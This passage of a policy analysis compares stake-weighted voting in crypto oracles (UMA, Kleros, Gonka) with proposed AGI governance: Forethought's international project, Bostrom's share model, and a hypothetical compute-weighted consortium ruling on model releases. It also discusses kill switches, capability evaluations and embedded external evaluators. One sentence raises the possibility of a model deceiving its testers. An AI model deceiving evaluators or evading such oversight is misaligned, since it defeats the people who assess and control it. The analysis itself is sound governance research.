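| 3 | 22% | 65% |
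| 7 | 13% | 71% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |
| 31 | 1% | 87% |

This agrees with Kleros's own estimate that controlling a court generally takes 51 per cent of its staked tokens. Random selection therefore protects against a large minority much better than against a majority. It also becomes expensive in the last rounds, since a case that goes through all four rounds in the table uses 56 jurors.

If nobody can serve twice on the same jury, an attacker is more likely to capture it when the honest stake is concentrated in a few holders. Suppose two honest holders have 35 per cent of the stake each and an attacker has 30 per cent, spread over many wallets. Once the program has drawn one of the honest holders, the attacker has 30 of the remaining 65 parts, or 46 per cent. If thousands of small holders had the honest 70 per cent, the attacker's share would stay close to 30 per cent. Kleros has described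 this effect in its research on juror selection. Concentration is therefore a concern even when no large holder is dishonest.

Kleros also rewards a lone dissenter who is proved right on appeal. According to the company Nethermind, the program settles each round separately but bases payment on the final outcome. If three jurors each put up a deposit D and the fee for each is F, a juror who is outvoted two to one and then wins on appeal gets all three fees and the other two deposits, or 3F + 2D. A UMA voter in the same position would have lost tokens. Paying one round according to a later one is one of the defenses against bribery that Buterin considered, but it is still vulnerable to an attacker willing to pay for the last round.

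The argument for Kleros rests mostly on this design, since there is little public evidence of how accurate its rulings have been or how often someone has tried to buy one. Like UMA's voters, its jurors have to guess what the others will think, so an ambiguous question would probably cause trouble there too. A fair comparison would give Kleros juries some Polymarket disputes that UMA has already decided, without telling them the result.

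### The list of approved proposers

UMA's main reform came in August 2025, when its token holders agreed to limit who may propose the outcome of a Polymarket question. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) states that anyone can still dispute a proposal and that token holders still make the final decision. The reform therefore did not limit voting, although some reports describe it that way.

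To get on the first list, an address needed at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy above 95 per cent. Only 37 addresses qualified, and they had made 96 per cent of all proposals. Their accuracy was 99.7 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for everyone else. At those rates, the 37 would make about 29 mistakes in 9,600 proposals and the others about 57 in 400. If the listed addresses made all 10,000 proposals with the same accuracy, the number of mistakes would fall from about 86 to 30, or by 65 per cent.

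The actual result was close to the calculated one. Between August and the first month of the new system, incorrect proposals fell 59 per cent and disputes fell 68 per cent, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). UMA then lowered the requirement to five proposals in six months, and by November the list had 177 addresses. A before-and-after comparison over two months isn't strong evidence by itself, but the calculation gives good reason to believe that the new system caused most of the drop.

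The reform fixed careless proposals but not capture. Votes stayed as concentrated as before, and the number of disputes rose sharply again in 2026, though the platform was growing too. According to the Polymarket Guide, one critic argued at the time that the problem was in checking proposals rather than making them, and that most of the listed addresses were bots. Bots do well on sports scores and crypto prices, but the disputes that matter most are about the meaning of words like "suit" and "permanent".

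The list also gave more control to the two organisations that run it. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which UMA holders approved, lets Polymarket decide who may propose in each market, how large the bond is and how long others have to object. Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company that develops UMA, can together replace the contract's code. Risk Labs also manages the default list at its discretion, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Newcomers can qualify only by making proposals in markets that do not use the list, so Polymarket can shut them out by using the list in every market.

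A newer contract, which connects UMA to the next version of Polymarket, goes further by letting only an approved account settle a question. If something blocks the normal route, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can still decide the result. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the contract in July 2026 and found no serious flaws, but it assumed that everyone with special permissions is honest. This design may well be safer than relying on a few large UMA holders, but it also gives Polymarket a way to decide results that could lose it customers or expose it to lawsuits.

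### Why recusal is hard to enforce

Biased judges are usually dealt with by recusal, which means standing aside from a case in which one has an interest. Recusal works when everyone knows who the judge is. The Sui Foundation could leave its stake out of the Cetus vote because the public knew which stake it owned, and Credit Suisse could not hide that a question was about its own debt.

At UMA, a careful voter can bet from a wallet that nobody can link to their votes. A rule barring people from voting on questions they have bet on would remove the careless and honest voters first, giving those who hide their bets a larger share of the remaining votes. Identity checks like Worldcoin's don't solve this, because they can show that a voter is one person but not what that person has bet on.

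UMA's own rules also discourage abstaining, because they penalize not voting and count abstentions against every answer. A recusal rule would have to exempt voters with a conflict of interest from the penalty and exclude their tokens from the total. Otherwise, honest voters would be penalized for recusing themselves, and a group with enough tokens could block a ruling by claiming a conflict.

Staff are easier to identify, so a norm may work for them. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards*, written by community members, asks employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs not to propose outcomes or join the discussion in contentious markets, since their opinion could sway voters. In 2026 Polymarket nevertheless posted its view on the Trump–Xi and Strategy markets before voting ended. Polymarket writes the questions, so clarifying their rules is part of its job, and it is hard to say when it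 should recuse itself.

A better approach for anonymous voters may be to make it harder to profit from voting on their own bets. Drawing jurors at random helps a little, because people who bet before a dispute don't know whether they will be on the jury, but a juror could still bet after being chosen. Polymarket could also require voters to register a wallet and refuse bets from accounts it can connect to that wallet. Some voters would evade this, but they would need another account and would risk losing the money in it.

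### Which of these would stop a determined holder?

The safeguards differ in what a large holder has to do to defeat them.

| What the safeguard does | Examples | How a large holder could defeat it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads votes | Caps, quadratic voting, better choice of delegates | Open more wallets, or buy identities | Caps and quadratic voting fail without identity checks; nobody has tested matching delegates by interest |
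| Raises the cost of abuse | Locks, waiting periods, larger juries on appeal, Lido's delay | Buy early and wait, or pay more | Locks have kept out last-minute buyers; Lido's delay has no reported use |
| Moves the final say elsewhere | Vetoes, emergency councils, an outside panel | Choose or influence whoever has the final say | Vetoes or refusals to certify stopped five of ten attacks; an outside panel settled Ardagh after the traders split |

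The table omits the approved list because the list reduces mistakes before a vote but doesn't limit large holders' power. It also omits recusal because recusal needs information that anonymous systems don't have.

Safeguards that make capture more expensive work only if capture would cost attackers more than they could gain. Waiting periods that would protect a small treasury may do little for one worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A veto's effectiveness does not depend on the treasury's size in the same way, although a larger treasury makes the veto holder more worth bribing. That person may still be easier to hold accountable than many wallets, since the public can know their name, ask for their reasons and replace them.

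The weak point of a veto is how its holder is appointed. At Compound, token holders voted on the appointment, so the large holders helped choose the person who is supposed to stop them. The credit derivatives panel is more independent of the members whose dispute it settles, but the industry still writes its rules.

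## Which AI bodies would give votes by stake?

Two of the most detailed plans for developing AGI would give votes by stake. Gonka, a blockchain network whose members supply computing power for AI, already does. In all three, one party could often get its way with little support from the others.

### Equity votes in an international AGI project

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. Nine countries would found the project. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The founders would pay for the project in proportion to their equity, hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and train no frontier models outside it without its approval. Other countries, including China, could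 join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that follow the project's rules on training AI | 10% | Apparently only for countries that join |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

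A country would also need more than 1 per cent of the investment to sit on the board of governors. Forethought does not divide the 15 per cent among the eight smaller founders. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 per cent and no seat. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A project that raised that much would need $520 billion from the United States and $150 billion from the other founders.

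### How far two thirds of the votes would limit the United States

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the nine founders for major decisions, such as choosing the company that builds AGI, deciding when to deploy a model, setting limits on the values its developers give it, and amending the treaty. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes for these decisions.

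The difference matters because the United States could approach or exceed two thirds of the votes without any allies. If all the equity carried votes, it would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The eight other founders have 15 points between them, so they could supply enough only if almost all of them agreed.

But shares carry no votes when a company or an individual buys them, so each purchase reduces the number of votes and raises the American proportion. If n percent of the equity carries no votes, the American share of the votes is 52 / (100 − n), which reaches two thirds when n is 22.

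| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Could the United States reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% set aside for countries that follow the rules | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% open to later buyers | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | Yes |

The last row may describe the project's first months. Forethought proposes selling the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs, so at the start the founders might hold all the voting equity. If only their equity counted, other countries would have to buy more than 11 percentage points before the American share fell below two thirds. The project would probably choose its AI company before then, while the United States could still make that choice alone.

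Requiring the founders' consent would prevent this, because any four of the other founders could then block a major decision, however little equity they had. The treaty may lack this rule by accident, since Forethought expects many details of the plan to be wrong, but the treaty is the part that would bind the members.

The plan also has checks that do not depend on votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once it has AGI. The draft treaty covers the location of the computing power but not the kill switches or the encryption.

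### Why the United States would get a majority

Forethought gives the United States 52 per cent mainly because it thinks a plan with less American control would be less feasible. The United States already leads in AI, and without an international project it would probably have one that it controls completely. By joining an international project and accepting some limits on major decisions, it would share the costs, recruit foreign researchers more easily and get first claim on the best chips.

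The other countries could also pressure the United States by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival project. Forethought argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

The same fact weakens the plan. One of Forethought's aims is that no single country controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The less the United States has to give up, the more the plan depends on the rules for major decisions and on the kill switches, which the draft treaty weakens or omits. Even so, the other countries would have more influence than in a purely American project, where they would have no votes.

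The main uncertainty is whether the United States would accept a smaller share. Forethought thinks American leaders would accept larger sacrifices if they expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, but thinks they probably won't expect this. At Intelsat, the United States eventually accepted a cap of 40 per cent, but only after its technological lead had shrunk. A group of countries that waited for the American lead in AGI to shrink might have to wait until after the most important decisions were made.

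### Shares in an AGI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom notes that the world is already fairly close to this. Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, for example, though a few people hold the controlling stakes.

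Bostrom prefers shares to a new international body because property law already exists and investors trust it. Foreign governments that owned part of the company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Rich and powerful investors would also have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover of the company. He argues that such a company could start quickly, while a treaty might take years.

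As an illustration, Bostrom suggests class A shares with one vote each, class B with 10 and class C with 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but only citizens of countries that agreed to rules on responsible AI could buy the other two. The company could also give class C shares to its founders and other key people.

Suppose that out of every 100 shares, 90 are class A, nine are class B and one is class C. The class A shares have 90 votes in total, the class B shares have 90 and the class C share has 1,000. The class C holders would have 1 per cent of the shares and 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom also suggests that a single country might be limited to 20 per cent of the shares. A foreign government that bought 20 per cent of the shares, all class A, would have only 1.7 per cent of the votes.

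The share classes also affect Bostrom's argument that open investment is fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which rises towards 1 as inequality grows. If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment looks slightly more equal.

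That estimate describes share ownership, but votes could be distributed very differently. If a handful of founders held the class C shares in the example, and the other 15 per cent of the votes were as unequal as stock ownership is now, the coefficient for votes would be about 1 − 0.15 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.985. Profits would then be more equal than under the national project, but votes would be less equal. Bostrom says that both should ideally be widely distributed. His numbers are only an example, and a company could avoid this concentration of votes by issuing fewer class C shares or none.

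Many shareholders would not cast their own votes either. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also make decisions for other people. Unlike voters electing a politician, though, most people choose an index fund for its cost, not for the decisions its manager will make.

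Another objection is that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of today's AI companies, whom some people blame for making AI more dangerous. Governments could tax their profits, and Bostrom expects tax revenue to spread some of the benefits, but taxes would not change who had the votes.

The host government would have the strongest position in Bostrom's plan, even if it owned no shares, because it could stop the company from releasing a product or developing a more advanced model. Bostrom sees this as an advantage, since both the company and the government would have to agree before a risky project went ahead. But foreign shareholders would have no vote on what the government blocked, and the government could also restrict exports of the most powerful systems to countries whose citizens had helped pay for them.

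### Votes for computing power

Gonka is a network whose members, called hosts, run AI models on their own chips for other people to use. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, only hosts can vote. They vote on software changes, which models the network supports and how to spend a common fund. At the end of each epoch, which lasts about a day, all hosts run the same kind of AI calculation at once. Each host's voting power for the next epoch is proportional to the number of valid results it produces.

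This rule solves the problem of people splitting tokens across wallets, because dividing chips between two accounts does not produce more results. People could still rent chips briefly to influence a vote, but a recent upgrade makes that a little harder by giving new or returning hosts no votes in their first epoch.

A host's votes on Gonka depend partly on how much of Gonka's coin, GNK, it locks up as collateral, though Gonka emphasises that nobody gets votes just for owning GNK. Each host gets 20 per cent of its voting power automatically and has to lock up GNK to get the rest. A host whose chips are worth 1,000 votes and that locks up half the required amount gets 200 + 0.5 × 800 = 600 votes. A host with the same chips and no collateral gets 200.

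The collateral is supposed to make voters bear some responsibility, because a host can lose part of it for producing invalid results or going offline, but it may be too small to do that. In February 2026, hosts voted on a requirement of about 10 GNK for each H100, an Nvidia AI chip, with a maximum loss of 0.5 per cent of the collateral per epoch. The only price available was $0.60 per GNK, from a sale of 20 million GNK to the company Bitfury for $12 million, which hosts had approved. At that price, the collateral for a chip worth thousands of dollars would have been about $6, and a host could have lost at most 3 cents a day on it.

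The February proposal failed because too few hosts voted, according to Gonka's *Announcements* (2026). The rules from the network's launch took effect instead. Gonka mentions a long-term goal of about 100 GNK per H100, which would still be worth only $60 at the Bitfury price.

Hosts have also voted on payments that may have gone to some of them. Gonka Data Base's *Community Pool*, an unofficial guide, describes a proposal that paid mining pools 367,538 GNK, worth about $220,000 at the same price, as compensation for losses in one epoch. The payment may well have been justified, but the guide gives no breakdown of the votes, so it doesn't show whether those pools voted on their own compensation.

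### The project team's extra votes

If votes depended only on computing power, anyone with a large data centre could take over a small network. To prevent this, the team behind Gonka runs three "guardians" that get extra votes during the network's early phase. According to Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation*, the software multiplies the total voting power of all the other hosts by 0.33334 and divides the result equally among the guardians, regardless of their own computing power. If the other hosts have 9 million votes, each guardian gets about 1 million, and the three together have 3 million out of 12 million, or 25 per cent.

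Gonka's conclusion that the guardians cannot pass or veto a proposal alone is true only when most of the other hosts vote. Under the rules in Gonka's *Voting on Proposals*, hosts that together hold at least 25 per cent of the total voting power must take part. A proposal then passes if more than half of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour, unless more than 33.4 per cent of all votes cast are "no with veto", a special option for strong objections. The last two thresholds are shares of the votes cast, so the guardians become more powerful as turnout falls.

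| Turnout, including the guardians | Guardians' share of the votes cast | What the guardians could do by voting together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | Neither pass nor veto a proposal alone |
| 60% | 42% | Veto any proposal |
| 40% | 63% | Pass or veto an ordinary proposal |
| 25% | 100% | Meet the quorum and pass a proposal alone |

The guardians can veto a proposal alone when turnout is below about 75 per cent and pass one alone when turnout is below 50 per cent. The multiplier puts them just above the 25 per cent quorum when the software sets their votes, but their share can drift during the epoch as other hosts' voting power changes.

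The 25 per cent is a target, and Gonka tells readers to look up the current figures on the live network. Its documentation doesn't show how the other 75 per cent is divided, so a few large data centres or thousands of small hosts could hold most of it. Allen and colleagues observe that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only". A published list of votes by host, with the owners identified where possible, would show whether that is true of Gonka.

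The guardians' extra votes end automatically once the network's total voting power reaches 15 million, which would take about 59,000 H100 chips at the February 2026 weights. The network was well below that when Gonka described the rule. Hosts can vote to change the threshold, and the guardians can take part in that vote, so they could help extend their own powers.

There is a good argument for keeping the guardians for now, because the largest AI companies own far more than 59,000 such chips and could easily outvote everyone else. But the team also has influence outside the votes. In February 2026, users could send requests to the network only through seven approved addresses, three of which belonged to the guardians.

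### When the measure of computing power changes

Any body that gives votes for computing power has to decide how to measure it, and changing the measure can change who has the votes. In February 2026 Gonka's hosts approved an upgrade that based voting power on how well chips run one particular AI model. The weight of the weaker version of Nvidia's older A100 chip fell from 129 to 17, and the weight of the most common type of H100 in Gonka's figures fell from 425 to 293. The owner of one such A100 went from having 30 per cent as many votes as the owner of one such H100 to having 6 per cent as many.

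Gonka reports that separate tests found the same differences in speed, so the new weights probably reflect useful work better than the old ones. But it expects the differences to change if the network adopts larger models. The hosts' choice of model therefore partly determines whose chips will earn the most votes next time.

Measurement can also fail completely. On 12 February 2026, two of Gonka's tests overlapped and the network apparently recorded no results from any host, which would have made every host's weight zero for that epoch. The hosts agreed to stop the blockchain until the developers had a fix, as they had done ten days earlier when they feared that too few hosts would pass the checks. They reacted quickly both times, but a large enough group could also stop the network for selfish reasons.

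### Who would rule on a breach?

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Approval is not on the list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority, and the United States could approve its own training runs. It could probably raise the limit the same way, because the treaty lets the project change it.

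Punishing a member that broke the rules would be harder. Enforcement is a major decision and needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any ruling against itself. The draft does not require the accused country to stand aside, and it sets up no outside court. If the United States had to stand aside, the other holders would have at most 48 points and would need 32 for a two-thirds majority. The eight other founders have only 15, so they would also need votes from later members.

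The treaty could instead let an expert committee decide whether a country had secretly trained a model, like the committee that could decide whether the project had reached AGI. But the United States would have most of the votes on any appointment to the committee that needed a simple majority.

In Bostrom's plan, shareholders would not judge breaches. The host government would enforce its own safety rules, and other governments could enforce theirs within their borders. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, foreign governments might also be able to sue it in American courts.

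These arrangements deal with breaches by the company. They are less useful if the host government breaks its promise and seizes the company, because the other countries would then depend partly on that government's courts. For this case, Bostrom suggests a kill switch. Each country, regardless of its shares, would have one key that regularly sends a signal to the data centres, which would shut down if too few signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, it would take six countries to stop the data centres. Forethought's encryption plan also counts countries equally, but it is easier to block, because only four of the nine would have to refuse.

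At Gonka, hosts check one another's results, and a host that fails loses its votes for the next epoch. The checkers have a conflict of interest. The network pays out a fixed number of coins per epoch (initially 323,000, according to Gonka) in proportion to voting power, so removing a competitor increases everyone else's share. Hosts also used to gain when a competitor lost rewards after failing a follow-up check. Since February 2026, those rewards have gone to the common fund instead, which is a simple way to stop checkers from profiting directly from a penalty.

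The conflict of interest may be a smaller problem than laziness. In late January 2026, hosts with about 36 per cent of the voting power submitted their own results but did little or no checking of other people's. Including hosts that did not take part, the share was about 48 per cent. Gonka called this critically high, blamed it for many hosts losing their votes, and then removed hosts that had ignored the checks. The software also now uses the guardians' votes to settle the result when the other hosts don't reach the required threshold, so the project team decides some of these cases.

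*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a consortium that would monitor computing power but not give votes for it. The G7 countries would help set up the consortium, which would be open to all countries and governed jointly by its member states. Anyone with a large group of AI chips in a member state would have to report the chips' location, power and users. The consortium would also set the level of computing power above which it considered training risky.

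The owners of the most computing power would then have the most to report but would get no extra votes. They could still influence the consortium through their governments, especially in countries that want their own AI companies to lead. CFG also does not specify how member states would vote or who would decide whether a company had filed a false report.

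## Which findings carry over to AI oversight, and which do not?

Conflicts of interest would probably be worse than at UMA in a body that gave technology companies votes by computing power, because nearly every ruling on AI would help some members and hurt others. Raids by anonymous buyers would mostly disappear, since the body's members would be known. But the body would lack one of UMA's few deterrents to bad rulings, because chips, unlike tokens, do not fall in price after one.

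### Who would have the votes

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around 25 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Votes allocated by computing power would therefore be concentrated from the start, as they are in most DAOs.

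If only those five companies had votes, Google's share would rise from a quarter to roughly 35 per cent (25/71). Google would be the largest voter but would need allies to win, unlike the United States with its 52 per cent in Forethought's project.

Low turnout is less likely to be a problem in an AI oversight body than in a DAO. Five companies with full-time representatives would presumably all vote, so each company's share of the votes cast would be close to its share of the total voting weight. Turnout could still matter in an open network with many small members, like Gonka.

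If votes were weighted by computing power, members would have reason to fight over the unit of measurement before they heard any cases. Epoch AI converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by comparing top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that this doesn't perfectly reflect performance on real work. About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia's, so a different unit could move votes between Google and the others.

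### Chips that someone else is using

Cloud companies closely resemble the crypto exchanges that voted with their customers' Steem tokens, because they own chips that other people use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If votes followed ownership, OpenAI would have few votes, and its cloud providers would vote with the chips it rents. Epoch AI also notes that Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other businesses and outside customers, and that Meta rents some of the computing power it uses. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Votes based on chip ownership would therefore be a poor guide to who is building the most advanced models.

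Allocating votes by compute use would be more accurate, but use is harder to measure. Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of use only in September 2026, for five developers. A company could also rent extra chips just before the count, though this would be slower and more visible than the flash loan that emptied Beanstalk. The body could make this expensive by averaging each member's use over a year.

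Companies that rent computing power to AI developers may also have a financial stake in those developers' success. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers, and OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since the companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026. Microsoft would therefore have a direct interest in any ruling on whether OpenAI could release a new model, even though it did not develop the model. A rule that required only the developer to recuse itself would not cover this conflict.

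### Is the model safe enough?

An AI oversight body would face some easy questions, such as whether a company had filed a report on time. As at UMA, a long record of correct answers to easy questions would be little evidence of how well it handles hard ones. The question of whether a model is safe enough to release is more like the dispute over the word "permanent" in the Iran market, and better drafting of the question would only partly help.

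Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the tests could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement was reasonable on the available evidence, but it would have been hard to refute someone who disagreed.

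A numerical threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's own later assessment, most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark estimate was 1.9, and other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

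Suppose a treaty imposed limits on any company that passed a factor of 2. An honest voter could have voted either way in October. A voter with money at stake could have chosen the profitable side and given the same reasons, and nobody could have shown that the vote was dishonest. In the Ardagh case, three lawyers could settle the dispute by interpreting a contract. A safety ruling depends on a forecast, so interpreting the treaty would not settle it.

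### Five firms vote on a release

In a hypothetical consortium, five firms, A to E, hold 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 votes, in proportion to their computing power. A firm may release a new model unless firms holding at least two thirds of the 100 votes vote to block it.

When A, the largest firm, wants to release a model, the other four have only 65 votes between them, so they can't block it even if they all think it is dangerous. A can also protect any other firm's model, because if A and the developer both vote against a block, at most 57 votes are left.

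The obvious remedy is recusal. If the developer has to stand aside, the body counts two thirds of the remaining votes.

| Developer standing aside | Votes left | Votes needed to block | Smallest groups that could block | Firm that could prevent any block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 43.4 | B and C, or B, D and E | B |
| B | 75 | 50 | A and C, or A, D and E | A |
| C | 80 | 53.4 | A and B, or A, D and E | A |
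| D | 88 | 58.7 | A and B, or A, C and E | A |
| E | 92 | 61.4 | A with any two of B, C and D | A |

Recusal moves the veto over A's cases from A to B. The other firms can now block A's model, but only if B agrees, because C, D and E have just 40 votes. In every row, one firm has more than a third of the remaining votes, enough to prevent a two-thirds majority.

A and B can protect each other, and both have strong reason to. If B votes to clear A's model this year, A can vote to clear B's next year, without either of them voting on its own case. Awrey feared that derivatives dealers would trade favours in this way. Nobody could prove it from the votes alone, since two firms that both thought the models were safe would vote the same way.

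Recusal also makes it easier for competitors to block each other's releases. B and C together can now stop A's release, and they may want to because A's model is better than theirs. Stopping B used to take A, C and D, but now A and C are enough.

The result also depends on whether members vote to approve a release or to block it. Suppose a release needs two thirds of the votes in favour, instead of going ahead unless two thirds are against it. With A standing aside, B can now stop A's model alone, because the other three cannot reach 43.4 without B's 25 votes, which protected A under the blocking rule. A body that worries more about dangerous releases than about delays would prefer the approval rule, but that rule gives A's nearest rival the most power over A's releases.

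Equal votes would solve only part of the problem, because the firms judging the developer would still be its competitors. If each firm had one vote and the developer did not vote, a block would need the support of three of the other four, so no single firm could prevent one.

### What would a false ruling cost, and whom?

The economic security condition requires that cheats lose at least as much as they gain. At UMA, they mostly risk a fall in the token's price, which Liu and colleagues consider a weak penalty because it is unrelated to the gain from a particular ruling and leaves no money to compensate the people harmed. Firms that vote by computing power would not face even that penalty, because their chips would run as well and earn the same rent the day after a false ruling as the day before. Any gain would therefore make a false vote profitable for them.

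The consortium could ask for cash deposits instead. Suppose B would gain $2 billion if A released a dangerous model, perhaps because A would run it on B's servers. Just over a third of the votes can prevent a block, so the corruption threshold is about 1/3 and the voters' deposits must total at least $2 billion / (1/3) = $6 billion. If the four voting firms paid in proportion to their votes, B would deposit 25/65 of this ($2.3 billion) and would lose money by clearing the model dishonestly.

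This arrangement has two serious gaps. Somebody other than the voters has to decide that the ruling was false before the body can take B's deposit, and on a question like "safe enough" that may be impossible until something goes wrong. The deposit is also based on B's gain, and the damage could be far greater. If the model caused $50 billion of harm, B's $2.3 billion would cover less than 5% of it. Most of the victims would have no vote and, unlike the traders who lose from a bad UMA ruling, would not have chosen to take the risk.

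A false ruling against a safe model harms different people. The developer loses sales and its customers lose a useful product, while the rivals who voted for the block gain. The developer knows who those rivals are and has lawyers who can challenge the ruling.

### Named members and courts

The biggest difference between a consortium of companies and a token vote is that a company blocked by its competitors would know whom to sue, unlike a trader who lost money to anonymous wallets. In many countries, rivals that agree to keep another firm's product off the market also risk heavy penalties under competition law. A consortium that could block releases would probably need a government's permission to exist.

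These legal threats would mostly discourage false blocks. If members wrongly cleared a model, the developer would have no reason to complain, and people later harmed by the model would struggle to prove that a particular vote was to blame. Cautious company lawyers might therefore advise members to clear doubtful models. Legal risk has already driven some firms off the committees that rule on credit defaults.

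Buying votes would be harder to hide than it was at Compound. Data centres take months or years to build and need land, power and suppliers, so a firm would struggle to double its votes in secret. But a bribe between companies would probably be cheap server capacity or a supply contract, which would be hard to tell from normal business.

### The case for giving votes to the powerful

The best argument for weighting votes by stake is that the largest chip owners may not join otherwise, as the history of Intelsat suggests. A consortium without Google or Microsoft would govern much less of the world's computing power, and a biased body that includes them might prevent more harm than a fair one that they ignore. The owners can also enforce a ruling against a model by refusing to run it on their chips.

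This argument is stronger for policy than for rulings on individual cases. Governments have generally accepted equal votes in court, and derivatives traders accept an outside panel, probably because each trader expects to be on both sides of such disputes over time. A large chip owner might accept a similar split, with weighted votes on budgets and general limits but an outside judge for decisions about particular models. It might also refuse, and nobody has yet seriously asked one.

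The other argument is about knowledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model shortly before its release will miss a lot, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. How dangerous a model is can also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which insiders understand best.

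But the insiders who know most about a model work for its developer, the one firm that should not vote on it. The other members would have to judge the model from whatever the developer was willing to show its competitors. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer is using but may not know whether the customer's model deceives the people testing it. So the members' knowledge is a good reason to question them as witnesses, but a much weaker reason to give them votes.

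### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began trying an alternative in autumn 2026, letting people from outside organisations work inside the companies and publish what they find. One requirement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Stake-weighted voting assumes the opposite, that people decide better when they have something invested.

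The arrangements differ a good deal. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with internal tools and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
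| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and records of past runs | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
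| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inner workings of models | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Critics told NPR that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can prove it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

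Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models may be the most serious limit. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will learn least about the most important models. The damage is reduced because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know they are relying on its judgement.

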